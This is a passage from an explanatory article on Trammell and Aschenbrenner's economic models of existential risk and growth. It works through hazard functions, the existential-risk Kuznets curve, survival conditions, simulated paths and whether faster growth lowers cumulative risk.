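If the workers stay and the scientists leave, the hazard does not jump, because the scientists' existing ideas still work just as well. It starts to climb only because consumption keeps growing. If the population and consumption per person each grow by 1 percent a year, and the share of workers in safety stays constant, the hazard rises by about 0.5 percent a year and takes nearly 140 years to double.

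Past safety research therefore affects the current hazard, which it would not in a pure flow model. Two societies with the same consumption and the same number of safety workers can face different hazards. If one has done more safety research, and the resulting ideas make each of its safety workers twice as productive, its hazard is 19 percent lower.

A society that has just become rich can immediately raise its output of safety goods by moving workers into producing them, while new ideas come later. Because the model leaves out forgetting, a society that neglected safety research for a century would still have all its old knowledge.

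### Rivalry between countries

In the discussion thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that people neglect existential safety more because of conflict and rivals' failure to strike bargains than because of low income. Shulman argues that if countries solved these problems and understood the risks, they could have high consumption and very low existential risk. While these problems remain, even a rich country may pay for weapons and dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered.

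A single planner for the world, by contrast, would have no reason to build nuclear weapons. The model assumes such a planner, so it leaves out one of the main causes of the danger.

Aschenbrenner concedes part of this in the draft, acknowledging that countries will probably spend too little on safety and that the curve therefore does not predict what any particular country will do. Aschenbrenner defends the planner as a rough guide to what institutions may aim for over the centuries. The planner also shows the most that perfect institutions could do for an impatient public.

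This is a better answer to free-riding than to rivalry. A country that receives only a quarter of the benefit of its safety spending will spend too little, but it will still spend more as it gets richer. The curve would keep its shape, but the hazard would be higher along it. If the hazard in Aschenbrenner's simulation were four times as high at every date, the chance of survival would fall from 19.3 percent to about 0.14 percent.

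Rivalry is worse because two countries in an arms race may both become richer and spend the extra money on more dangerous weapons. The model does not imply that income growth would end the race.

### How much depends on the formula

The three cases depend on ε and η staying constant. But safety technology might be weak today and powerful later. With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, extinction is certain if η stays at 0.2 forever. If η later rose to 0.5, continued growth would make the world safer. Someone who had applied the formula to today's η would then have wrongly concluded that extinction was certain.

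Consumption goods also differ in how dangerous they are. A society could reduce risk without a matching fall in consumption by replacing coal power with solar power, or by giving up one hazardous technology and keeping the rest. This amounts to lowering ε. In the third case, Aschenbrenner's planner can contain the risk only by cutting consumption until life is no longer worth living. A planner who could cut only the dangerous goods would have a better option.

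The third case also relies on population growth as the source of new ideas. If the population were instead constant and technology improved at a steady rate by itself, society could hold consumption constant while its output of safety goods grew exponentially. The hazard would then fall exponentially for any ε, provided η was above zero.

A different change to the model, lowering λ for safety research, makes the outlook worse. Aschenbrenner gives both kinds of research the same λ, but extra scientists may add less to safety research than to other research. A common worry about AI is that safety work is harder to divide among many researchers. With the simulation's ε and η, survival is possible if r = 0.5, but halving λ for safety research lowers its r to 0.25 and makes extinction certain.

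Other extensions could matter as much. A model could include a planner who is unsure of ε and η, or use separate values of them for AI and biotechnology. It could also assume that scientists can't work out how to control a technology until someone has invented it, whereas Aschenbrenner's model allows safety ideas to come first.

Two of the conclusions don't depend on the exact formula. The first is that richer people have more reason to trade consumption for survival, as long as γ is above 1 and safety spending works. The second is that a time of perils can arise from a few simple assumptions about wealth and risk, without many predictions about particular inventions. This makes the time of perils more plausible, though it doesn't show that the assumptions hold in the real world.

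Another argument for faster growth uses no model of safety spending. Suppose that growth either always raises the hazard or always lowers it, and that nobody can stop growth. If growth always raises the hazard, humanity is doomed at any speed of growth, so people who care only about permanent survival may as well speed it up in case it lowers the hazard. But this assumption that growth always has the same effect doesn't hold on a Kuznets curve, where growth first raises the hazard and later lowers it.

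### Consumption or technology?

David Thorstad, who ranks the Kuznets curve among the best arguments for the time of perils, objects to the consumption term, C, in the hazard formula. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, existential risk in the model comes from consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Without the link to consumption, the *Summary* argues, the model gives no strong reason to think that these risks will fall.

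The danger from engineered pathogens, for example, depends on whether someone knows how to make one, and hardly at all on how much people consume. In Aschenbrenner's model, moving workers from consumption to safety lowers the hazard in two ways, because it reduces consumption (C) and increases the output of safety goods (H). If technology is the real source of danger, only the second effect remains, since a richer society would still be willing to pay for more safety goods.

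Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote to their 2024 paper that the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They drop the two research sectors and let technology improve at a constant rate by itself. The hazard now depends directly on the level of technology and on how much consumption society gives up for safety, and for any given policy it rises as technology improves.

This answers the objection as Thorstad put it. But the new model also assumes that a society can make any technology safe enough by giving up enough of the consumption that the technology makes possible. This is plausible for a factory process that a government can ban, but less plausible for a pathogen recipe that anyone can download, because the recipe stays dangerous even if everyone else gives up most of their income.

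## The 2024 model in which current spending sets the risk

In the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reduce the problem to the single choice of how much consumption to give up for safety at each moment. The model still produces an existential-risk Kuznets curve, and their December 2025 revision keeps the same mechanism.

### The hazard function

Write A for the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume if it ignored safety. A grows at a constant rate g. The planner chooses x, the share of this potential consumption that society keeps, which lies between 0 and 1. Then

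consumption: C = Ax
hazard rate: δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. If x = 1, society adopts every technology as it arrives and spends nothing on safety. If x = 0.9, it gives up a tenth of what it could consume. The formula closely follows Stokey's pollution function.

The condition α > 0 means that technology is dangerous on balance. If x stays the same, 1 percent more technology raises the hazard by about α percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this as a concession to pessimists, to show that humanity may survive even if progress has always raised the risk and would keep raising it if policy didn't change.

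The condition β > α means that a society with improving technology can always become safer without becoming poorer. To see this, replace x with C/A in the hazard function:

δ = δ̄ × C^β / A^(β−α).

With α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard is proportional to C²/A. If technology doubles and society devotes the whole gain to safety, consumption stays the same and the hazard halves. If β were no greater than α, holding consumption constant would not lower the hazard as technology improved, and humanity could avoid eventual extinction only by letting consumption fall towards zero. The 2024 model rules this case out by assuming β > α, and Aschenbrenner's earlier draft set a similar case aside.

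The condition β > 1 means that safety spending has diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up the first tenth of potential consumption removes 19 percent of the original hazard. Going from 80 to 90 percent given up sacrifices the same amount of consumption but removes only 3 percent of the original hazard.

The flow assumption enters here, because the hazard function contains only today's x. In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the planner as giving up consumption for an "instantaneous reduction" in the hazard rate. With β = 2, cutting x from 1 to 0.5 immediately reduces the hazard to a quarter. If x returns to 1 a century later, the hazard immediately quadruples, because the earlier sacrifice provides no lasting protection.

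This makes the planner's problem much simpler. The best x depends only on today's technology and how it will improve, so the planner doesn't need to know what earlier generations spent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this property history independence.

### When safety becomes worth paying for

The planner uses the standard welfare formula

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

which becomes the logarithm of C when γ = 1. With γ = 2 it is the familiar 1 − 1/C.

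The value of the future, v, is the discounted expected welfare of everyone from now on, given that humanity is still alive. Extinction today would destroy this value.

Suppose the planner cuts consumption by 1 percent for a short time. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), so the welfare lost is 1 percent of C × C^(−γ), or 1 percent of C^(1−γ). In return, the hazard falls by about β percent. Since a catastrophe would destroy v, the gain is β percent of δ × v. So the planner compares

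cost: C^(1−γ)
benefit: β × δ × v.

If the cost is higher than the benefit even at x = 1, the planner gives up nothing. As in Stokey's model, a poor society with γ above 1 is in this position. Its future is also not yet worth much, which lowers the benefit further.

As technology advances while x stays at 1, consumption grows at rate g, so the cost falls at (γ − 1)g a year. The hazard grows at αg, which raises the benefit. The value of the future rises too, because β > α means that a society that starts with better technology could match a poorer society's hazard at every future date and still consume more. Since the cost falls and the benefit rises, the two can be equal only once, at a date that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call t*.

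From t* onward, the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep cost and benefit equal:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v.

Consumption keeps growing, though more slowly, so the left side falls when γ is above 1. Since v is still rising, the hazard must fall.

The result depends on the catastrophe being total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast their model with work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck on disasters that destroy a given share of consumption. Someone who would give up 5 percent of their consumption to avoid losing half of it would give up the same 5 percent at any level of wealth. People become willing to give up a larger share as they get richer only if the disaster takes away something other than consumption, such as their lives.

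### Long-run growth and the survival condition

When γ is above 1, welfare can't exceed 1/(γ − 1) a year. The planner discounts future welfare at rate ρ, so the value of the future, v, can't exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). With ρ = 2 percent, that limit equals fifty years of the highest possible welfare, however long humanity lasts.

In the long run v therefore hardly changes, and the hazard must fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). The hazard function also makes it proportional to C^β/A^(β−α). Setting these two expressions in proportion gives

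C^(β+γ−1) proportional to A^(β−α),

and the growth rates in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Proposition 1 follow directly:

consumption grows at (β − α)g / (β + γ − 1)
the hazard falls at (β − α)(γ − 1)g / (β + γ − 1)
the share kept, x, falls at (α + γ − 1)g / (β + γ − 1).

The discount rate appears in none of them. A more patient planner chooses a lower hazard, but that hazard eventually falls at the same percentage rate as a less patient planner's. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, halving the discount rate makes the hazard at each date about 43 percent lower in the long run.

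This explains how a planner who hardly cares about the year 10,000 can still make choices that let humanity survive until then. The planner never values the future at more than about fifty good years, but the welfare lost by giving up 1 percent of consumption shrinks towards zero, so the sacrifice eventually becomes worthwhile even to protect those years from a tiny hazard.

When γ = 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1, so giving up 1 percent of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount at every income. Only the rising value of the future, v, can then lower the hazard. Welfare is the logarithm of consumption, which grows exponentially, so v grows roughly in proportion to time. The hazard therefore falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for cumulative risk to stay finite.

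With g and ρ both at 2 percent, α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard in year t approaches 1/t. The chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000 is then about one in ten, as is the chance of surviving from year 10,000 to year 100,000.

With γ below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the cost of safety. The hazard then settles at a constant level, so extinction is certain. Permanent survival is therefore possible in this model if and only if γ is above 1.

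The table uses the same values of g, ρ, α and β. For γ above 1, the last column assumes that the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls at the long-run rate from the outset. Cumulative risk is then the starting hazard divided by the rate of decline.

| γ | Long-run growth of consumption | Long-run behavior of the hazard | Years for the hazard to halve | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
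| 0.5 | 1% a year | settles at 0.5% a year | never in the long run | 0 |
| 1 | 1% a year | falls like 1/t | longer each time | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.95% a year | falls 0.1% a year | about 730 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 0.8% a year | falls 0.4% a year | 173 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.67% a year | falls 0.67% a year | 104 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.5% a year | falls 1% a year | 69 | 90% |

Passing the threshold therefore does not ensure good odds of survival. At γ = 1.1, survival is possible but unlikely, because the hazard takes seven centuries to halve.

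Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economists whose estimates of γ are above 1. Those estimates come from how people today work, save and invest. The model applies them to people who consume thousands of times as much, and there is no way to check whether γ stays above 1 at that level. If extra consumption kept adding to welfare in ways nobody has yet thought of, the planner might never want the last reductions in risk.

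The survival condition also assumes that technology grows exponentially. If A grew only in proportion to t^k, the hazard would fall as a power of t instead of by a fixed percentage per period. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, k would have to exceed 5 for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever.

### The simulated path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with g = 2 percent, ρ = 2 percent, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. They suggest treating the start as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so that year 75 is 2024. Technology starts at A = 2, which makes a year of life in year 75 worth four times a year's consumption, close to a recent estimate. They set δ̄ at 0.00012, which makes the hazard in year 75 about 0.1 percent.

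These values give the following path, with approximate figures after year 100:

| Year | Potential consumption (A) | Share given up | Actual consumption (C) | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 75 | 9 | 0% | 9 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 15 | 0% | 15 | 0.18% |
| 200 | 109 | 71% | 32 | 0.11% |
| 300 | 807 | 92% | 68 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 5,960 | 97.5% | 149 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 970 million | 99.998% | 17,500 | 0.004% |

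In year 0, the cost of giving up 1 percent of consumption is about thirty times the benefit. By year 75 it is about twice the benefit, and around year 100 the two are equal and the hazard peaks.

The probability of surviving forever from year 75 onward is about 65 percent. That corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, compared with 1.65 in Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation.

The peak is close, but the descent is slow. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4 percent a year:

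(2 − 1) × (1.5 − 1) × 2% / (2 + 1.5 − 1) = 0.4%.

Just after the peak, the hazard falls slightly faster, by about half a percent a year, because the value of the future is still rising. Even so, it does not return to its year-75 level until about year 200, and more than half of the cumulative risk comes after that. Only about 8 percent comes before the peak. On these numbers, the "time of perils" lasts several centuries.

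Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose δ̄, α and β partly to make the hazard peak at around year 100 and the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast. The value β = 2 is a convenient choice, since in their appendix they derive a β above 86 from an estimate of what well-targeted safety spending could achieve.

The table also shows that the later safety depends on continuous spending. In year 400 the hazard is about 0.04 percent a year because society is giving up 97.5 percent of what it could consume. If it stopped spending on safety (x = 1) for a single year, its chance of extinction in that year would be about 51 percent under the hazard function. In year 75 society is spending nothing on safety, so there is no spending whose interruption could raise the hazard. The model's planner never makes mistakes, so the risk of a lapse is not included in the 65 percent.

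The assumption is just as extreme in the other direction. A society that had ignored safety for four hundred years and survived could immediately obtain the full protection of year 400 by adopting the right x.

### Why the peak coincides with the first spending

In the simulation, the hazard rises only while society spends nothing on safety, and it starts falling as soon as spending begins. This doesn't seem to match history. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that spending on existential safety has risen from almost nothing over the past century, while the hazard has arguably risen too.

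The 2024 paper traces the problem to the first unit of safety spending. With β = 2, giving up the first 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by about 2 percent, a modest return that a poor society is right to refuse. Stokey's pollution model has the same kink for the same reason.

Their repair makes the first unit of safety extremely productive. They multiply the hazard function by

(1 − (1 − x)^q) / x,

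where q is a number between one half and 1. (They write ϵ for q.) With q = 1, the extra term equals 1 and the original function returns. With q = 0.6, giving up the first 0.1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by about 1.7 percent instead of 0.2 percent, and giving up the first 1 percent lowers it by about 7 percent. For ever smaller sacrifices, the return per unit grows without limit.

Some spending is now worthwhile as soon as the future has any value. At first spending is small, and the hazard keeps rising because technology is improving. Later the planner spends more, and the hazard gradually levels off and falls. The long-run growth rates don't change, because they depend on how the hazard behaves when x is close to zero, where the extra term is a constant.

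The repair depends on how productive the first units of safety are. If they are too productive, the planner spends heavily from the start. If they are not productive enough, early spending outweighs the effect of new technology, and the hazard never rises.

The smoother curve, with q = 0.6, is also a better description of what a planner would do than of what anyone is doing now. In year 75, the planner is already giving up a little over 1 percent of consumption. For the whole world, that would be several hundred billion dollars a year. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this figure a great underestimate for their purposes, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many measures that people take mainly against smaller disasters. But the planner's spending is several thousand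 times Ord's estimate.

### Redundant safeguards

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an alternative to the power function x^β, which isn't derived from any particular mechanism. In the alternative, each unit of consumption carries a small risk of catastrophe and has safeguards that society attaches to it. A catastrophe happens only if every safeguard on a unit fails.

Society produces C = Ax units of consumption and A(1 − x) units of safety goods, so there are (1 − x)/x safeguards for each unit of consumption. Each safeguard multiplies the risk by the same factor. The hazard rate is then

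δ = δ̄ × Ax × e^(−b(1−x)/x),

where b measures how good one safeguard is. If each one halves the risk, b is about 0.69.

At x = 0.25, for example, every unit of consumption has three safeguards, which cut its risk to an eighth. Consumption is also a quarter of its level at x = 1, so the hazard is 1/32 of its level there. At x = 0.1 there are nine safeguards per unit, and the hazard is about 1/5,000 of its level at x = 1, compared with 1/100 in the original function with β = 2.

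Safety is much cheaper in this version, so in the long run the planner reduces the hazard faster and gives up consumption far more slowly. The hazard falls at (γ − 1)g a year, which is 1 percent with the simulation's values, compared with 0.4 percent in the original model. The share of potential consumption that society keeps falls in proportion to 1/t, whereas in the original model it halves about every 58 years.

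The assumption that safeguards fail independently is optimistic. Nine safeguards that share a weakness, such as a design error or a corrupt inspector, may protect little better than one. If failures often coincide, the hazard would fall less steeply as society adds safeguards, and the original function might be more accurate.

These safeguards are also flows, because society has to keep maintaining them alongside the production that they protect.

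### Risk from developing technology

Both functions treat the danger as a state risk. To model transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the original hazard function by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ (zeta).

If technology grows at a constant percentage rate, its speed of progress is proportional to its level, A. The extra factor is then another power of A, so the model works as before with α + ζ in place of α. Survival now requires β to be greater than α + ζ, and γ must still be above 1. Under these conditions, the hazard still rises and then falls.

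So the Kuznets curve does not depend on which kind of risk technology poses, at least while technology grows steadily, though the kind of risk does influence the effect of speeding up or slowing down that growth.

### How general the curve is

In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop the exact formulas and ask which features of the hazard function are needed when γ is above 1. They assume that technology grows without limit, that safety spending never has increasing returns, and that the hazard is zero when consumption is zero. They also assume that a 1 percent cut in x lowers the hazard by at least as much as a 1 percent increase in technology raises it.

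Under these conditions, the hazard was close to zero in the distant past, when technology was primitive, and it approaches zero again in the distant future if consumption grows without limit. As people get richer, giving up a percentage of their consumption barely reduces their welfare. If the hazard stayed well above zero, it would always be worth giving up more consumption to reduce it, so the planner would keep doing so until the hazard was close to zero.

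A hazard that starts and ends near zero must peak somewhere in between. The conditions don't rule out several peaks, so the smooth single hump comes partly from the simple formula.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general result that society spends nothing on safety in the distant past is weaker than it sounds, because the proof extends growth backward until people are so poor that life is not worth living and the future has no positive value. They admit that this takes the model too literally, but argue that large sacrifices for safety would not have made sense in early societies, where consumption was low and the planner would have valued the future less.

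Consumption need not grow without limit, even if the hazard function meets all of the conditions in the appendix. Suppose that α = β = 1, which meets them and makes the hazard proportional to Ax, or consumption. Better technology then improves safety only if people consume less, and the planner eventually stops consumption from growing. With the simulation's values of δ̄, γ and ρ, consumption stops at about 24, less than three times its level in year 75. The hazard then stays at roughly 0.3 percent a year, so extinction is certain.

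The planner's patience can also matter. For some hazard functions, an impatient planner lets consumption grow forever, while a patient one stops its growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see this as one way calls to end growth could fit their model, even though technology keeps improving.

Unlimited consumption growth is still not quite enough for survival, because the hazard has to fall faster than 1/t. The hazard falls roughly in proportion to C^(1−γ), so consumption must eventually grow faster than t^(1/(γ−1)), which is t² if γ = 1.5 and t^10 if γ = 1.1. Exponential growth at any positive rate eventually meets this condition.

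The general conditions still rest on the assumption that a richer society could keep its old consumption, spend everything else on safety, and be no worse protected than before. They do not justify this assumption, which remains doubtful for engineered pathogens.

### Giving up nearly everything

With the original hazard function and with both variants, the share of potential consumption that society gives up tends to 100 percent. The same thing happens in Stokey's model, and Brock and Taylor objected that actual spending on pollution control is only a percent or two of GDP.

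People in the model consume about seventeen times as much in year 400 as in year 75, even though by then they give up 97.5 percent of what they could consume. The share they give up is so large because potential consumption has grown much faster than actual consumption.

The sacrifice also includes every dangerous product that society could make but decides not to. National accounts don't record products that nobody makes, so the sacrifice need not show up as spending. This partly answers Brock and Taylor's objection, but it makes the claim hard to test. Nobody can measure x, because nobody can observe how much humanity would consume if it adopted every available technology without precautions.

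The prediction is politically severe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that prohibiting technology is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". Von Neumann meant bans on invention, whereas the planner in this model lets invention continue, with A growing at rate g, but leaves nearly all of what people invent unused. Inventors might not keep working at the same pace for a society that used so little of their work.

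Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the implication. They stress that their model is not an argument against regulating risky technology, because one of the main benefits of growth in the model is that it brings strict regulation sooner. They mention the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a reaction to calls for heavy regulation of AI, which could be read as a claim that x should never be far below 1, but nothing in their paper supports that view.

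*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cites the rising share of spending on health and the sharp rise in alternative energy research as evidence that societies do move in this direction. The energy example suits existential risk better, because the whole world benefits from a more stable climate. But it fits the 2024 model awkwardly, because a better solar cell keeps reducing emissions long after the research funding for it ends.

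## Why faster growth lowers total risk in the 2024 model, and the 2025–2026 revision

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard keeps rising for about 25 years after the present, and faster growth would make it rise sooner. They still conclude that faster growth improves humanity's chance of permanent survival, because a society that grows faster spends less time in danger.

### Adding up risk by level of technology

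If technology always improves, society passes through each level of technology exactly once, so cumulative risk can be added up level by level instead of year by year. Write Ȧ for the speed of progress, meaning the number of units by which A rises in a year. Crossing one unit takes 1/Ȧ years, so

X = ∫ δ dt = ∫ (δ/Ȧ) dA.

The first integral runs over time and the second over levels of technology.

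In the simulation, for example, potential consumption rises from 9 to 10 soon after year 75. At 2 percent growth, this takes about 5.3 years and adds 0.006 to X. At 4 percent, it would take half as long and add 0.003.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an acceleration as faster movement through some range of technology levels, with no change in speed at other levels. The order of inventions stays the same. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology and the cumulative hazard X is finite, any acceleration lowers X. If X is infinite, extinction is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't change that.

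A permanent acceleration can sometimes turn certain extinction into likely survival. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year divided by A. If A = 1 + t, the hazard falls like 1/t and extinction is eventually certain. If A = (1 + t)², the hazard falls like 1/t², the cumulative hazard X is only 0.01, and humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving forever.

This argument does not depend on a planner, but it also gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. The Kuznets curve is meant to provide that reason. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that without one, anyone who sped up progress to reduce risk would be acting on "blind hope".

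A temporary gain in technology differs from an acceleration because society later loses the gain and still has to pass through all the same levels of technology. In year 75 of the simulation, 10 percent more technology for one year would raise that year's hazard by 10 percent. In year 200, it would lower the hazard by about 2 percent because the planner would respond by giving up more consumption.

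Even a permanent gain in technology can raise cumulative risk if technology is growing very slowly. For example, a society might stagnate for 99 years at an annual hazard of 0.1 percent and then grow at 2 percent a year. Raising its technology by 10 percent from the start would add about 0.01 to X during the stagnation. The society would later reach each level of technology nearly five years sooner, but that would subtract only about 0.005 from X.

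### The ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through an example in which technology suddenly jumps by 22 percent in year 75. This is ten years' growth at 2 percent a year, so society skips the risk it would have faced between years 75 and 85:

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 = 0.011.

The chance of surviving forever is multiplied by e^0.011, or about 1.011. It rises from 65 percent to about 65.7 percent.

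For people living through the leap, the chance of extinction over the next ten years rises from 1.1 to 1.3 percent. In the simulation, a society that leaps is less likely than one that doesn't to be alive at any given date for about a century, and more likely after that. In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual view that people who care most about the distant future should want slower progress.

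Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat a jump in technology as a jump in time because, they say, optimal policy in the model is "history-independent". A society that jumps to year 85's technology therefore chooses year 85's x and faces year 85's hazard, and everything that follows happens ten years early.

This assumption is strong. It implies that a society that jumped overnight from year 200's technology to year 300's would immediately be as safe as one that had spent the century in between running laboratories, training inspectors and learning from accidents.

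If protection took time to build, the society that leaped would have year 300's technology but only year 200's protection. That combination never occurs on the original path, so cutting a century out of the original hazard curve would no longer give the correct total risk.

### More care before the growth arrives

An acceleration that takes time has a second effect. People who expect faster growth have a more valuable future to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety even before they become richer. This lowers the hazard at each level of technology, and society also spends less time at each level.

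In the simulation, once the planner is spending on safety, a 10 percent rise in the value of the future lowers the hazard by about 7 percent and consumption by about 4 percent. But the value of the future has an upper limit when γ is above 1, and by year 200 it has reached about four-fifths of that limit. At that point, even the prospect of unlimited wealth could lower the hazard by at most about a sixth. In year 75, when the planner is spending nothing on safety, a small rise in the value of the future has no effect.

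Greater patience also makes the future more valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that raising the level of technology can eventually have an effect on survival comparable to that of lowering the discount rate by the same proportion. With their central parameter values, though, 10 percent more technology lowers the hazard at each date by only about 2 percent in the long run, whereas dividing the discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7 percent. With α = 1 and β = 2, technology has the larger effect only if γ is above 3.

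### Why permanent stagnation is fatal

If technology stops improving forever, the hazard in this model stays at a constant level above zero, so extinction is certain. Stopping in year 75 of the simulation would leave the hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity an expected future of roughly a thousand years.

Going back to a safer time would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the resets kept happening, one replay would presumably end in catastrophe.

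The result concerns a permanent stop, and a temporary pause adds far less risk. If technology stood still for ten years from year 75 and then resumed its old path, X would rise by about 0.01, and the chance of permanent survival would fall from 65 percent to a little over 64 percent. A pause that improved safety even slightly could easily make up for this, but the model excludes that possibility because nothing people learn during the pause lowers the hazard afterwards.

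When γ is below 1, humanity eventually dies out with or without economic growth, but growth can make this happen much sooner. With γ = 0.5 and the simulation's other values, growth leads to a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, or an expected 200 years until extinction. Stagnation at the starting level of technology would give a hazard of 0.024 percent a year, or about 4,200 years. Someone who wanted humanity to last as long as possible would therefore choose stagnation in this case.

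### When progress itself is dangerous

With transition risk, moving faster also means running risky experiments more often, which the hazard function represents with the extra factor Ȧ^ζ. If ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard per year. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another.

With x held fixed, the risk from advancing technology by one unit is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1), since faster progress raises the yearly hazard but reduces the number of years the advance takes. Acceleration therefore lowers risk if ζ < 1, has no effect if ζ = 1, and raises risk if ζ > 1. Jones's Russian roulette model, in which each discovery carries the same danger whenever it happens, corresponds to ζ = 1.

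A planner who is already spending on safety responds to faster progress by giving up more consumption. This raises the threshold from 1 to

1 + β/(γ − 1),

which is 5 if β = 2 and γ = 1.5. The table shows what happens to the risk of crossing a small range of technology if society briefly doubles its speed there. A value below 1 means that the acceleration lowers risk.

| ζ | Risk multiplied by, with x fixed | Risk multiplied by, if the planner adjusts x |
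|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.66 |

In the row for ζ = 1, doubling the speed would double the yearly hazard if consumption stayed the same, but the planner cuts consumption by 24 percent, so the hazard rises by only 15 percent. Since the crossing takes half as long, the total risk falls by 43 percent.

The higher threshold applies only once the planner is giving up some consumption. Before that the threshold is 1, and in the simulation the present falls in this earlier period. The higher threshold is 2 when γ = 3, and it falls as γ rises because a planner with a high γ is more reluctant to cut consumption and so responds less to the extra danger.

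Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the benefit of running experiments at the same time. In the formula, giving up a given share of consumption reduces the risk from every current experiment by the same proportion, however many there are. Suppose β is close to 1 and there are two experiments to run. Halving the risk of each means halving consumption for two periods if they run in sequence, but for only one if they run together.

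Assuming that one safeguard can cover many projects is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect a leak from any laboratory in a city, but wrong for protective equipment, because two laboratories need twice as much of it as one. The threshold of 5 is therefore not reassuring for a danger whose safeguards have to be built separately for each project. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model is "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

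If developing technology is the only source of risk, stopping completely is the safest choice, because the hazard falls to zero. Slowing down can still be worse than continuing at the old speed. A society that slows down eventually runs all the experiments that stopping would have prevented.

### The revision and the safest growth rate

Trammell and Aschenbrenner released a revision on December 23, 2025. Later work, including *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, cites a version dated January 5, 2026. In the revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the rate of technological growth that minimizes cumulative risk and conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

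The revision criticizes earlier studies for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. Stagnation is safe only if existing technology poses no danger. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, reproduces a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine state risk, the danger from existing technology, with the risk from experimentation. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate can be finite, but with any state risk "it remains positive".

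Suppose, for example, that humanity has to advance from one level of technology to a higher one, and that state risk is 0.1 percent a year. Let ζ = 2, so that transition risk halves when the advance takes twice as long.

| Years taken | State risk (X) | Transition risk (X) | Total (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.104 |

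Twenty years is the safest pace here. If state risk were ten times lower, the safest pace would be about 63 years, and it would be infinitely slow only if state risk were zero.

Even a tiny state risk makes the safest growth rate positive, so knowing that it is positive is not very informative. The policy question is whether technology is now growing faster or slower than that rate. If it is already growing faster, slowing down would reduce risk. The answer depends on the sizes of the two risks and on ζ, and nobody has measured any of them.

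The new framing is therefore more guarded than that of the 2024 paper, which said that concern for long-term survival should typically be a reason to speed up. It has also influenced models of AI such as Gan's, which takes the division between state risk and step risk from the 2026 version.

In the revision, growth can reduce risk indirectly in two ways, through the Kuznets curve and through the faster arrival of technological solutions. The second effect depends on which technologies arrive first, since a vaccine helps less if it comes ten years after the pathogen.

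The 2024 results don't cover changes in the order in which technologies are developed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that subsidizing a dangerous technology that nobody would otherwise have invented may raise risk, and so may speeding up a dangerous technology without also speeding up the technologies that protect against it. They also accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the speed of all research. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Philip Trammell* page, Trammell is now studying how the speed and order of new technologies affect catastrophic risk.

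### If safety policy doesn't keep up

The planner in the model reacts to new technology immediately and correctly. To show how much depends on this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time at a fixed rate, regardless of technology. The hazard is A × x, with x = 1/(1 + t)². If A = (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If A = (1 + t)^1.5, technology advances too fast for the safety measures and extinction is certain.

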